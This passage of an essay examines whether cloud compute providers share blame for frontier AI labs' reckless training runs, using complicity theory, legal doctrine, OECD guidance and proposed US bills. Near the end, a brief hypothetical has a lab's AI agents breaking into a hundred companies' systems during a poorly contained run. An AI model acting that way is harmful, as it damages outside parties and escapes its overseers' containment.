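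Some agencies contributed more than others. Lepora and Goodin consider the original arrangement of the camps definitely essential to the abuse, because it didn't separate soldiers from civilians. Separating them later was practically impossible, and everyone who entered automatically received the legal protection due to refugees. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, also asked for lists of people who should get food, and the militia leaders compiled them. When security worsened, UNHCR paid for 300 guards but let the camp leader choose them. By contrast, supplying food and water during the cholera epidemic was at most potentially essential, and only if the FAR diverted the supplies and might have needed them for its military aims.

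Compute providers also make their most consequential decisions at the start. A confidentiality clause, for example, may shape everything that follows, as the decision to let soldiers and refugees settle together did. Judging a provider only by the chip-hours it supplies each week would miss this earlier contribution.

In other respects a provider's position looks worse than the agencies'. The agencies gave supplies to refugees, and the militias stole some of them, whereas a provider delivers computing power directly to the lab. The agencies were also trying to save lives, while a provider mainly wants to earn money. Lepora and Goodin say that good intentions don't protect anyone from blame for the consequences of their actions, but the lives at stake could still help to justify the aid.

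The comparison favours the provider in one important way, because people dispute whether frontier labs do anything wrong. By the time the agencies were working in the camps, the FAR had taken part in a genocide, so nobody could seriously dispute that it was a wrongdoer.

In discussing the camps, Lepora and Goodin also consider special duties, which none of the formula's four factors obviously includes and which they treat separately as making blame worse. If a swimmer drowns at a crowded beach, everyone who could have saved her may be to blame, but the lifeguard on duty is more to blame because lifeguards have a special duty to save swimmers. A cloud company doesn't normally have a special duty like this to the public. But if it promised a government that it would monitor dangerous training runs, it could acquire one, and failing to monitor them would then be worse than a similar failure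 by a company that had promised nothing.

### Disputes about the framework

Slim finds the framework "a bit clunky" but thinks it will help organisations work through their options. He also expects some readers to find it too concerned with consequences, especially those who would refuse any involvement with certain regimes or industries. Someone who considers frontier AI such an industry won't much care whether a provider scores 0.12 or 0.7.

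Dropping the numbers would make the scale less clunky. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, use the factors as a list of questions. They imagine a doctor at a fertility clinic that advertises expensive extra treatments with little evidence behind them. The clinic's board encourages doctors to offer these treatments routinely. The doctor knows about the policy and takes part voluntarily, and the clinic needs doctors to provide most of the treatments. Stanbury and colleagues conclude that she is complicit even if she doesn't share the clinic's commercial aims.

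Stanbury and colleagues conclude from this that the doctor has to respond in some meaningful way. She might challenge the policy, reduce her own part in it, or at least explain why she stays while raising her concerns. They distinguish her from a colleague who never uses the treatments but knows that others do and keeps quiet, and so acquiesces without contributing. A cloud company would be in his position if it knew that a lab was misusing another company's machines but none of its own machines were used in the run.

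French (2016) raises a more basic concern in *Complicity: That Moral Monster, Troubling Matters*. He discusses the legal doctrine that can make one person liable for another's crime, and finds it troubling as a way of holding people morally accountable for what others do. The formula answers part of this concern, because an accomplice's score depends on her own knowledge, contribution and purposes. But the score also depends on how bad the principal's act is. Two equally informed providers could supply the same number of chips and get very different scores because one lab was planning something much worse. Lepora and Goodin can reply that helping is a worse choice when the provider foresees a worse wrong. That seems a good answer, provided that the provider could foresee it.

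Lepora and Goodin published a joint reply to French and to Steven Ratner, an international lawyer. Ratner had mostly applied their framework rather than criticized it, arguing that it could help explain why international law sometimes forbids states to assist or tolerate other people's wrongs. In their reply, Lepora and Goodin acknowledged some disagreements but gave priority to developing the framework. Among other things, they discussed how judging acts in advance differs from judging them in hindsight, and what institutions should do about complicity.

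Philippe Calain is much more sympathetic. In *Response to ‘On Complicity and Compromise’ by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin* (2017), he notes that Lepora and Goodin's strict definition requires only a causal link to a wrong and knowledge of it, which he calls perhaps controversial but convincing. Kutz would dispute the causal requirement, and courts that require purpose would dispute that knowledge is enough.

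Lepora and Goodin's formula also doesn't separate the *scope* of a provider's blame from its *degree*. Collins and de Haan's *Interconnected Blameworthiness* distinguishes the two: scope is which things someone is to blame for, and degree is how much she is to blame for them. It argues that shared intentions, influence over one another and common knowledge widen the scope of each group member's blame for what the others contribute. A provider that designs chips with a lab might therefore be to blame for more of what the lab does than one that only rents out computing power, without necessarily being more to blame for each thing. It is therefore safer to score a provider for one clearly described wrong at a time.

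*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes a rival approach for AI supply chains, which divides responsibility according to how much each company's intentions shaped the harmful output at its own stage of the process. A provider that intended only to rent out chips would presumably get a very small share. Lepora and Goodin's scale could give it a good deal more blame, because knowing contribution counts even without any intention to shape the model. The difference shows in the 2026 paper's own example, a recent lawsuit over a suicide linked to a chatbot. Google had no direct part in deploying the chatbot but remained a defendant because it had allegedly supplied the underlying technology knowing the risks. Lepora and Goodin would start with that alleged knowledge and contribution.

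## Can supplying compute be justified even if it is complicity?

A high score on Lepora and Goodin's scale doesn't prove that a provider should have refused to supply the lab, because the score leaves out any good that came from supplying it.

People accused of complicity can defend themselves in three ways. The shopkeeper who supplied the crowbar might deny that he was complicit, because he had every reason to think the customer was a carpenter. He might admit that he helped but offer an excuse, such as that the burglar had threatened to wreck his shop. Or he might claim that he was justified. Suppose a child is trapped in a burning house next door, and only the burglar is strong enough to force the door. The shopkeeper hands him a crowbar, knowing that the burglar will keep it and rob someone that night. The shopkeeper has helped with a burglary, but he was right to hand over the crowbar.

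An excuse concerns the person, while a justification concerns the act. We might forgive the shopkeeper who sold under threat without approving of the sale, but we would want anyone in his position to lend the crowbar for the fire. It is harder to distinguish an excuse from a denial of complicity. Under Lepora and Goodin's minimum conditions, someone who contributes involuntarily, or through ignorance that isn't her fault, isn't complicit. Lesser pressures leave her complicit but reduce her responsibility. A provider that keeps supplying compute because stopping would cost it billions in damages has at most a partial excuse.

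Excuses are also little help to a company still deciding whether to sign, because it needs to know whether supplying the lab would be right. It may later plead that it was under pressure, but it can't treat that as a reason to go ahead.

### Right overall, wrong in one respect

Lepora and Goodin's example of justified complicity is Oskar Schindler, who kept company with Nazis and contributed to the German war effort while protecting more than a thousand Jews. The contribution still counts against the act, so Schindler needed a justification, but he had an excellent one. It also seems to follow that a justified accomplice should contribute no more than the good requires. Schindler, for example, would have had no reason to make shells if he could have protected as many people by making only saucepans.

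Pete Buth and colleagues discuss the work of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in *"He who helps the guilty, shares the crime"?* (2018). They agree with Lepora and Goodin that a complicit choice can be the right one, but they argue that talk of complicity exaggerates what helpers are responsible for and doesn't help them decide what to do.

Buth and colleagues discuss Myanmar, where MSF was treating up to 35,000 HIV patients in several states. It also wanted to help the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority in Rakhine state. In 2014, after MSF treated dozens of people wounded in violence there, the government told it to leave Rakhine. MSF decided to stay in the rest of the country, even if it had to suspend its work in Rakhine and keep quiet about what was happening there. Critics said that its silence helped the killers. Buth and colleagues accept that the silence may have contributed to the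 killings, and that MSF was responsible for taking that risk, though not for the killings themselves. But this didn't settle whether MSF should stay, because nobody else would have treated the HIV patients.

They also warn of *moral narcissism*, in which an organisation cares more about looking good than about the people it could help. An agency might leave a country to avoid complicity when staying would do far more good.

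Walker and London (2018), in *Weight(s) of complicity*, reply that ignoring complicity can encourage a moral narcissism of its own. They distinguish the risk of contributing to wrongs or bad outcomes from risks to an organisation's integrity and to public trust in it. They doubt there is a single best way to weigh these risks, and suggest that a mix of agencies with different priorities may do more good than agencies that all follow one framework.

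Buth and colleagues are right that a charge of complicity doesn't settle whether an organisation has acted wrongly. But it does mean that the organisation needs a justification, which is most of what Lepora and Goodin want the charge to establish. Cloud companies also face a different temptation from aid agencies. With so much money at stake, they are more likely to overestimate the good a lab will do than to refuse to supply it out of excessive concern for their own purity.

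Walker and London's mixture of priorities would work less well for computing power. Some aid agencies can denounce a government while others stay and treat patients, and both do some good. But if only some providers refuse a reckless lab, it will rent from others that have spare capacity.

### What the benefits can justify

A provider could argue that the good done with its machines in medicine, science and safety research outweighs its contribution to a lab's wrong. Few people deny that AI has benefits. Even Adam Schiff, a US senator who has proposed one of the strictest AI bills, expects it to bring great opportunities for science and innovation (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

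The argument fails if the good comes from other customers. A hospital may use a provider's chips to search for new drugs, but the provider could serve the hospital without also serving a reckless lab. In MSF's dilemmas the good couldn't be separated from the harm, because MSF couldn't treat its patients in Myanmar without the government's permission. A provider can usually do the good without the harm by renting the same chips to someone else.

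The benefits of the lab's own model are harder to separate from the wrong. If it is wrong to build the model at all, its benefits depend on the wrong and might justify helping. If the wrong is only building it too hastily, only the benefits of having the model sooner count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would lead to treatments that save 10,000 lives a year, and that the lab skips three months of safety tests. Releasing the model three months sooner saves about 2,500 lives. If the tests would have cut the chance of an accident that kills ten million people by 0.1 percentage points, they would have saved 10,000 lives on average, so skipping them isn't justified. With a cut of only 0.01 points, they would have saved 1,000, fewer than the haste saves. Nobody can estimate such a small probability that precisely, so a provider that relied on this argument would mostly be guessing.

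Buth and colleagues suggest giving serious, immediate harms more weight than speculative future gains. They were discussing whether MSF should stop treating refugees stranded between Syria and Jordan in the hope of forcing a better long-term solution. Their rule would count against using cures that may arrive in ten years to justify harm that a lab's agents are doing now. It is less useful for judging the risk of catastrophe, because that is speculative too.

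A provider's best case seems to be supplying compute for safety research. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, which defends services for drug users, describes an argument by Timothy Kirschenheiter and John Corvino that a needle exchange isn't complicit even if drug use is immoral, provided that what makes something wrong is the harm it causes. A provider whose chips were used only to test a lab's models for dangers could similarly argue that it isn't complicit, rather than that its complicity is justified, because its help would make the lab's work less harmful.

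But a provider that supplies computing power for a training run is more like someone who supplies the drug, and so *enables* the harm in the sense that Kirschenheiter and Corvino borrow from Mellema. A provider that wanted to support safety research could offer cheap computing power for that research alone.

The provider's motive raises a further difficulty. If a man shoves a stranger out of spite and happens to save him from a falling brick, philosophers disagree about whether the rescue justifies the shove. A provider is in a similar position if it signed purely for the money and considered the benefits to cancer patients only when journalists asked. Its motive doesn't change whether the supply does more good than harm, but it makes the provider less admirable.

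### Backing the more careful lab

A provider might instead say that it supplies a lab because that lab is more careful than its rivals. Since AI chips are scarce, supplying a careful lab leaves less computing power for careless ones.

This is a good reason to prefer one lab to another, but not to supply either. Suppose a careless lab would use the gigawatt in a way that adds two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and a careful lab would add one. Renting to the careful lab is better than renting to the careless one, but renting to ordinary businesses would add nothing to the risk and would also keep the chips from the careless lab. To justify supplying the careful lab, the provider has to show that the lab brings large benefits, or rely on the lab's own claim that its presence makes its rivals safer.

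The provider also has to judge which lab is more careful, and well-informed people disagree. Anthropic presents itself as the safety company. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would arguably make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that it showed business interests outweighing concern for safety. A lab could lobby for a weak law and still test its models thoroughly, so the draft isn't strong evidence about Anthropic's training runs. But a provider that chose Anthropic on its reputation alone would be relying on a reputation that people who follow the company closely dispute.

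Amazon and Google are poorly placed to judge whether Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, because they own part of it. Amazon and Microsoft each supply both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company can justify both sales by saying that it prefers the more careful lab. It could say that both labs are more careful than some third lab, but then it should be able to name a lab that it turned away.

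The case for selective support is stronger when the provider attaches conditions. If a provider offered priority for scarce chips to any lab that let an independent auditor check its safety tests, labs would have a reason to become more careful, and the provider wouldn't have to guess which labs were already careful.

### The telephone company's defence

A third justification, unlike these two, doesn't require the provider to form a view about what its customers do. On this view, computing power is general infrastructure, and its owners should serve every lawful customer, as telephone companies do.

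Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, gives the fullest version of the comparison in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), though he is discussing whether victims should be able to sue an AI developer when a customer misuses its model. He compares AI to electricity, railways and the telephone network. If a fraudster cheats thousands of people by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay if its badly maintained lines start a fire, but it would make no sense to sue it because a customer misused electricity. Ball argues that such technologies have so many uses that making their suppliers pay for every misuse would be like charging them for "the negative externalities of civilization itself".

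The comparison seems to suit a cloud company even better than a lab, because renting out machines is closer to supplying electricity. But Ball's conclusion is about lawsuits. A phone company that knew a gang was using its lines to rob pensioners, and kept the lines open for the fees, might not be legally liable to the victims but still deserve blame.

Ball also points out that many of these protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. Under his proposal, developers would earn protection by submitting to outside oversight. Someone who applies his argument to cloud companies should therefore expect them to accept duties in return for their neutrality.

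The neutrality argument's more worrying point is that a few companies would decide who may build advanced AI if providers could refuse any lab they disapproved of. Nobody elected these companies, and a rejected lab would have no right of appeal. Most of them also build competing models, so they could use safety as a pretext for cutting off a rival.

These are good reasons to limit how providers choose, but they don't show that providers should never refuse. A provider could publish its conditions in advance, apply them to its own models too, and let someone independent decide disputed cases. It would then have much less room to favour itself than if it could refuse for any reason.

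Hyperscalers are also far from neutral now. A telephone company has millions of customers on standard terms and can't know what most of them are doing. Google's contract with Anthropic, by contrast, is enormous and covers a single customer. Ball himself argues that frontier AI is relatively easy for the law to oversee because so few firms build it. That also means a provider has few frontier customers to consider. Providers also buy shares in some labs, design chips with them, and may put their own needs first when capacity is short, which makes it hard for them to claim a telephone company's neutrality.

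The defence is weak when a company builds a data centre for one lab, but much stronger for the ordinary cloud business, in which thousands of strangers rent a few chips each.

### Whose job is it to judge?

A provider can still argue that judging the labs is the government's job. Many politicians agree that the companies shouldn't do it. "No industry gets to police itself," said Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of a proposed federal law, in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A government can demand test results that no provider has a right to see. It doesn't own shares in the labs or sell them chips, and voters can replace it.

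Ball distrusts a central regulator. He expects professions that feel threatened by AI to lobby the regulator to slow the technology down, and he notes that the agency enforcing America's chip export controls has lacked money despite support from both parties. He would have competing private bodies certify the labs, but the government would authorise and oversee those bodies. Under both his plan and Jacobs's, those judging the labs would therefore have public authority, which a cloud company lacks.

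By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | What labs would face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (revised version) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
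| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the labs | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing a model |

The duties that Hashim and colleagues describe fall on developers. But developing a model takes computing power, so if a regulator used the SAFE AI Act to limit computing power, providers' records would help show whether a lab had complied. Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers should have legal obligations and ethical responsibilities, and that one of their roles should be to act against customers who break the rules. A provider in that role would be enforcing a public decision, which largely answers the worry about private power.

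None of the three proposals is law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that Congress had no consensus and that President Trump opposed regulation. His administration has since done more than his opposition suggests. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise its current approach to approving models, and that a White House group has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act now, the Commerce Secretary could soon halt a dangerous model in an emergency, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, long enough for a lab to finish seven ten-week training runs.

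Until there is a law on frontier AI, providers seem to be in a similar position to drivers at a junction where the traffic lights have failed. Drivers can normally trust one another partly because the state puts up lights and punishes people who ignore them. When the lights fail, repairing them is still the state's job, but a sensible driver slows down. Likewise, providers have less right to assume that someone else has checked whether frontier AI should be built, though the lack of a law doesn't make them the proper judges of that question.

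Cloud providers could begin by acting on lesser wrongs that hardly anyone disputes. A provider that suspended a lab for hiding a failed safety test wouldn't be deciding who may build AI. There is a stronger case for letting elected governments decide whether anyone should build frontier models at all. Even so, if a provider's directors were convinced that a training run would probably kill people, they couldn't justify supplying it by saying that Congress hadn't yet acted.

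Providers can also write their contracts to prepare for a law. Amazon's contract with Anthropic runs to 2036, so its terms will probably still matter long after Congress decides whether to pass one. A provider that believes judging is the state's job could promise to suspend a run whenever a regulator orders it to. That belief would be hard to take seriously from a provider that lobbied against having a regulator.

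If the SAFE AI Act passed and worked as its sponsors hope, a provider could reasonably rely on evaluators who had seen the lab's tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, the provider would have less to rely on, because a lab could complete the whole process without having to meet a binding federal safety standard.

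## How large is the provider's share, and does it lessen the lab's?

A provider that supplies a reckless training run without a good justification deserves some blame for it, but this need not lessen the lab's blame. The lab's executives might be glad to see Amazon or Microsoft blamed, and critics of the labs might prefer not to mention the cloud companies. Both would be assuming that any blame the provider receives is subtracted from the lab's.

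### Blame and money

On the fixed-total model, everyone's shares of responsibility must add up to 100%. On the non-subtractive model, each agent answers for its own actions, and several agents can each be fully responsible for the same harm.

Suppose a reckless run does damage that would cost $100 million to repair. On a scale from 0 to 1, say the lab's blame is 0.9 and its provider's is 0.3. A court divides the bill in proportion to blame. Then an investigator discovers that a second provider, as blameworthy as the first, also supplied the run.

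| | Blame, one provider | Payment, one provider | Blame, two providers | Payment, two providers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab | 0.9 | $75 million | 0.9 | $60 million |
| First provider | 0.3 | $25 million | 0.3 | $20 million |
| Second provider | – | – | 0.3 | $20 million |
| Total | 1.2 | $100 million | 1.5 | $100 million |

The discovery saves the lab $15 million, but it doesn't make the lab any less reckless. The non-subtractive model therefore suits blame. If blame had a fixed total, a murderer who recruited nine equally willing accomplices would be only a tenth as guilty as one who worked alone.

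The fixed total suits compensation, because the victims lost $100 million and would be overpaid if each of the three companies had to pay the whole sum. Kaiserman likewise denies that responsibility is a fixed quantity to distribute among the guilty, but accepts that some civil cases require a court to divide a fixed loss. Many legal systems also let victims claim the whole loss from any one wrongdoer, who can then try to recover part of it from the others. That rule would matter if a lab went bankrupt, since a hyperscaler could probably still pay.

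A provider can also lessen the lab's blame by giving it false information. If the lab was told that the provider's network was sealed off from the internet when it wasn't, the lab might have a good excuse for what followed. The lab would have the same excuse even if the provider's engineers had made an honest mistake and deserved no blame, so the excuse doesn't depend on the provider taking on some of the lab's blame.

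Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, argues that two people can each be fully blameworthy for a single act. In his example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, knowing there is an 80% chance Omar will kill Mouzone in revenge. Omar freely decides to do it. In a second version, Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with an 80% chance of success. Blomberg thinks Stringer is equally to blame for the killing in both versions, and that Omar is also fully to blame in the first. By "fully" he means without excuse, and in proportion to how bad a wrong the person intended and foresaw.

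The example resembles Bazargan-Forward's comparison of a friend with a machine, but it also shows that sharing the blame doesn't reduce the second agent's blame. It doesn't show that a cloud company would be fully to blame, because Stringer intends the killing. Blomberg expects less than full blame for someone who brings about another person's wrong through recklessness or negligence, and this would normally include a provider that only wanted the rental income.

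### Measuring a contribution

Kaiserman also thinks that accomplices are usually less than fully responsible, but he locates the difference in causation. Terry Pratchett and Neil Gaiman wrote the novel *Good Omens* together. It makes no sense to say that Pratchett authored it "a lot", but he may well have contributed more to it than Gaiman did. Kaiserman thinks causes work the same way. When several events jointly cause something, each event's contribution depends on how close it came to being enough by itself:

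contribution of one cause = chance of the effect given that cause ÷ sum of the chances of the effect given each joint cause

His example is a killer with two helpers, one who sold him a gun and one who tracked down the victim. If guns are easy to buy but the victim is well hidden, the killer would probably have found a weapon anyway, so the seller contributed little and the tracker a lot. If guns are scarce and the victim is easy to find, the seller contributed more.

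Applied to a training run, the joint causes are the provider's supply and the lab's plan, including its staff and data. Suppose that, given the supply, there was a 60% chance that the lab would go ahead and finish the model. When chips are plentiful, a lab with such a plan has a 90% chance of getting machines from somebody and finishing. When they are scarce, its chance is only 20%. The provider's contribution is then:

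- plentiful chips: 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4
- scarce chips: 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75

These figures, unlike the centrality scores for three providers, are true shares, because the contributions of joint causes always sum to 1. With scarce chips, the provider contributed 0.75, so the lab's plan contributed only 0.25. But the lab also started the training, which was enough by itself to cause the harm once the machines were running. Kaiserman calls an agent *fully* responsible for what her act caused and *partially* responsible for what it only helped to cause, provided that she acted freely and culpably. On his account, the lab would be fully responsible and the provider partially responsible, to a degree of 0.75. He admits that the line between a contribution of 0.99 and causing the harm outright is somewhat arbitrary.

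The formula supports the earlier conclusion that scarcity makes a supplier's role more serious, but it also has the awkward consequence that a less selective provider contributes less. Suppose the lab has only one possible provider, so its chance of finishing depends on whether that provider agrees. If the provider accepts only 20% of such projects, it contributes 0.75 when it accepts this one. If it accepts 90% of them, it contributes 0.4, because its willingness to accept most projects made the lab's success likely from the start.

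Kaiserman could reply that the chances depend on what we treat as background, and that a provider's own eagerness shouldn't be part of it. If we assumed that an ordinary supplier would agree half the time, both providers would contribute about 0.55. He could also say that the eager provider is more culpable, since he thinks responsibility has three dimensions (freedom, culpability and causation), each of which comes in degrees. But he concedes that there is no obvious way to combine the three into an overall figure, so we can't read a contribution of 0.75 as 75% of the lab's blame.

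### Convicting the helper of the crime

Much of the common law allows helpers to be punished as principals. Under an English statute of 1861, anyone who aids or abets a serious offence is liable "to be tried, indicted, and punished as a principal offender". Spanish law gives the principal's penalty only to helpers whose contribution was necessary.

Kaiserman wants to abolish the English rule, partly because it ignores how much a helper did. American courts have convicted a woman of theft because she held a thief's baby while he emptied a till, and someone else of making illegal liquor because they brought the distiller his lunch. Judges can often give a minor helper a lighter sentence, but in England a murderer's accomplice gets the same mandatory life sentence as the murderer. In an English survey, nearly 80% of people thought a murder charge was inappropriate for someone who helps or encourages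 a killer.

Kaiserman also objects that the rule makes the helper's guilt depend on the principal's. In one of his cases, a woman hands a man a gun that she knows is loaded with real bullets, assures him that it contains only blanks and encourages him to frighten someone with it. The man kills the victim but doesn't commit murder, because he meant no serious harm, so she can't be an accomplice to murder. Courts can sometimes avoid this result by treating the man as her innocent tool, but Kaiserman doubts that he is innocent, and the approach doesn't work for every crime.

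Kaiserman's most basic objection is that nobody should be convicted of a crime she didn't commit. He would create a new offence of contributing to the causing of a death, with longer sentences for larger contributions, and keep murder for people whose acts caused the death. The new offence would still deter people from helping criminals, which is how defenders of the present rule justify it. A woman who helped a thief by holding a baby would no longer be convicted of theft.

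A critic should therefore blame a cloud company for supplying a reckless training run and not for the training itself, which the lab did. The difference is more than verbal when the provider knows something the lab doesn't. Suppose a provider discovers that its network isolation is broken, tells the lab that everything is fine, and lets a dangerous run go ahead. The lab reasonably relied on its supplier, so it may have done nothing wrong. If so, the provider can't be complicit on the ordinary definition. On Kaiserman's account, it is still responsible for a share in causing the harm. That seems right, though "complicity" may be the wrong word for it.

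### Answering for someone else's part

Collins and de Haan disagree with the idea that people should answer only for their own contributions. They set out three principles for the scope of each person's blame when a group does harm:

- *Portion*: each member is to blame only for her own contribution.
- *Overlap*: each is to blame for her own contribution and for part of what the others contributed.
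- *Full Scope*: each is to blame for everything the group did.

Kutz's Complicity Principle is a version of the third. Collins and de Haan think it applies too widely. They imagine three adult siblings who each set out to protect the youngest in the family from a bully. Two of them tell the bully off, but the eldest beats him up. The other two didn't expect this or know he was capable of it. On Kutz's view, all three must answer for the beating. Collins and de Haan think this makes the other two's responsibility depend too much on luck.

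They would choose between the principles by how closely the members are connected. If members share no intentions, have no influence over one another and lack common knowledge of both, Portion applies. The stronger these connections are, the more the members' scopes overlap, and Full Scope applies only when all three connections are at their strongest. A group here can be any collection of agents, so a lab and its provider could count as one. Portion would then suit a company that rents standard machines to a lab it hardly talks to, and Overlap would suit one that designs chips with the lab. But a chip-design partner that the lab had deceived about a failed test would be more like the siblings who only told the bully off.

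Influence is the most important of the three connections for a hyperscaler, because Collins and de Haan count influence that someone could reasonably have used but didn't. If a provider could have persuaded a lab to finish its safety tests but never tried, the lab's failure to finish them also falls within the provider's scope. A supplier that is hard to replace usually has more influence, so it can be answerable for more even if it never uses that influence.

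The lab is no less to blame when its scope of blame overlaps with the provider's, since both companies are then to blame for the same act. The overlap doesn't determine how much each is to blame. Collins and de Haan suggest that the group's harm sets a range and that each person's own conduct determines where in the range she falls. In their example, which uses numbers they admit are made up, blame for a joint wallet theft might run from 1 to 20, and blame for taking part in a genocide from 2,000 to 3,000. The least guilty participant in the genocide is then far more to blame than the ringleader of the theft.

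That ranking is sensible, but if the actual harm sets the range, bad luck could move a provider from one range to another. Collins and de Haan themselves think that a drunk driver who kills someone is no more to blame than one who gets home safely. Lepora and Goodin's rule of judging a provider by the harm it could have foreseen would fit that view better.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

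A score of 0.75 is little help to a company deciding what to do. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights instead sort companies by how they are involved in a harm, with different duties for each category. Debevoise and Enodo (2017), in a draft paper on what the terms mean, explain the difference between the second and third categories in this table.

| The company | What it should do |
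| --- | --- |
| causes the harm | Stop or prevent it, and repair the damage |
| contributes to it | Stop contributing, repair the damage to the extent of its contribution, and use its influence to reduce the rest |
| is directly linked to it through a business partner | Use its influence to reduce the harm, with no duty to repair it |

The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, applied the same categories to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance is voluntary, and most of its examples concern companies that develop and deploy AI systems. But the OECD explicitly says that compute providers and cloud companies should follow it too, as suppliers of inputs. The OECD also rejects the cake model, at least for duties, saying that "one enterprise's responsibility should not be shifted to others".

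It isn't obvious whether a compute provider contributes to a lab's harm or is only linked to it. The OECD counts a company as contributing if it facilitates or encourages another company's harm, or if the two companies' activities together cause it, but the contribution has to be substantial. Supplying two-fifths of the computing power for a run could hardly be called trivial.

The OECD's examples suggest, however, that supplying a large share isn't enough to make a provider a contributor to harm. In one, a company sells worker-monitoring software to a firm with a record of unlawful union-busting, which uses it to identify and dismiss organisers. The seller has contributed to that harm. In another, a university gets the same software for a study of productivity and then secretly monitors its own staff. The seller hasn't substantially facilitated that harm, because it had no warning from either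 the customer's record or the stated use. By the same reasoning, a provider could supply every chip for a reckless run and still be only "directly linked" to the harm, if it had no reason to expect recklessness. Kaiserman would say that this provider contributed but wasn't culpable, whereas the OECD's use of "contribute" already implies some culpability.

A company can also move from one category to another. The OECD describes a developer of a cancer-detection system that buys labelled images from a supplier whose workers suffer psychological harm from reviewing graphic pictures. At first the developer is only linked to the harm, but if it keeps buying and does nothing, it may become a contributor. A provider that learns of a failed containment test and keeps the machines running would be in a similar position, but it might have days rather than years to react.

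In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch welcomes the guidance's general approach but criticises the final text for not identifying the many risks that AI poses to people and the environment. The guidance is therefore more useful to a compute provider that has already recognised a lab's conduct as dangerous than to one still wondering whether it is.

### Asking, setting conditions and using influence

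Before a provider signs a contract, it should find out whether the customer develops AI and roughly what kind. If the answers suggest a high risk, the OECD expects the provider to ask the customer directly:

- which safety standards it has committed itself to;
- what serious risks it has found, and how it ranks them;
- what it has done or plans to do about them, and by when;
- how it checks whether its precautions work;
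- how it would help anyone its systems harmed.

A lab could answer all of these questions without showing the provider its code or training data. If it refuses, the provider can keep asking and meanwhile consult academic studies, safety ratings and reports by campaign groups. A cloud company with thousands of small customers may concentrate on the most serious risks, which would normally mean examining its few frontier labs closely. Confidentiality is a legitimate concern, and the OECD suggests addressing it through non-disclosure agreements or by letting a trusted third party see the information.

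The answers are of little use unless the provider can act on them. The OECD recommends writing expectations into contracts and tying long-term commitments to the other company's conduct. A provider could, for example, make a lab's next block of chips depend on whether it had completed the tests it promised for the last one. The OECD also mentions restricting services that an AI system needs, such as running its servers, as one way to put pressure on a customer after a sale. Few suppliers have as much influence as a compute provider, because its product is a service that most suppliers offer only as a minor addition to theirs.

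The OECD also suggests concentrating on "control points", where a few companies deal with many others and are, or soon will be, regulated and audited. It gives chip manufacturers and foundation models as possible examples and doesn't mention cloud companies. Hyperscalers are clearly few and deal with many companies, but it is less clear that anyone audits them for what their customers train.

A provider with shares in a lab has further options. The OECD's advice to investors includes raising concerns privately, voting against directors and, as a last resort, selling their shares. Amazon and Google have little scope to vote against Anthropic's directors, since their shares generally carry no votes. Providers can also join together to put pressure on a lab. They would have to respect competition law, but the OECD thinks genuine efforts to promote responsible conduct don't usually break it,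 and advises companies in doubt to ask the competition authorities.

The OECD treats ending the relationship as a last resort, for when attempts to reduce the harm have failed or have no realistic chance of working. That is reasonable for a clothing company whose factory could improve over several years, but a series of warnings might take longer than a ten-week training run. The OECD does allow a company to leave because the harm is so severe. It also treats temporary suspension as an intermediate step, which would usually suit a training run better. A provider that can't leave should keep watching the lab and reconsider when circumstances change. The OECD adds that explaining publicly why it stayed may be in the company's own interest.

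### Helping to repair the damage

If a provider has contributed to a harm, it should help to put the victims back where they would have been without it. The OECD's list of ways to do this includes compensation, medical and legal help, apologies and changes that stop the harm from happening again. Suppose a lab's agents broke into a hundred companies' systems during a run that the provider knew was badly contained. The provider could pay part of the cost of cleaning up and hand over network traffic records, which the lab may not have, to help the victims work out what the agents had done.

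The companies could dispute what percentage "to the extent of their contribution" means. The provider's contribution might be 0.4 or 0.75 on Kaiserman's formula, depending on how scarce chips were, while dividing by blame gave 25% in the earlier example. Victims shouldn't have to wait for the companies to resolve this, so a fair arrangement would pay them first and let the lab and its providers settle the division afterwards, ideally by a rule they had written into the supply contract.

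A provider that was only linked to the harm has no duty under these standards to repair it, although it should press the lab to compensate the victims. Morally, that may be too little. Collins and de Haan mention Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who hits a child and feels remorse, although they think he is not at all to blame. Most people would think badly of him if he just drove on. A cloud company that had innocently supplied a disastrous run, and earned hundreds of millions of dollars from it, would likewise have reason to help the victims without admitting guilt.

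The OECD ranks risks by how far anyone could undo the harm, as well as by its gravity, reach and likelihood. Critics worry most about a catastrophe, where repair is limited because nobody could compensate the dead and there might be no court left to apportion damages. A provider can therefore meet its responsibilities for that risk only before the harm occurs.
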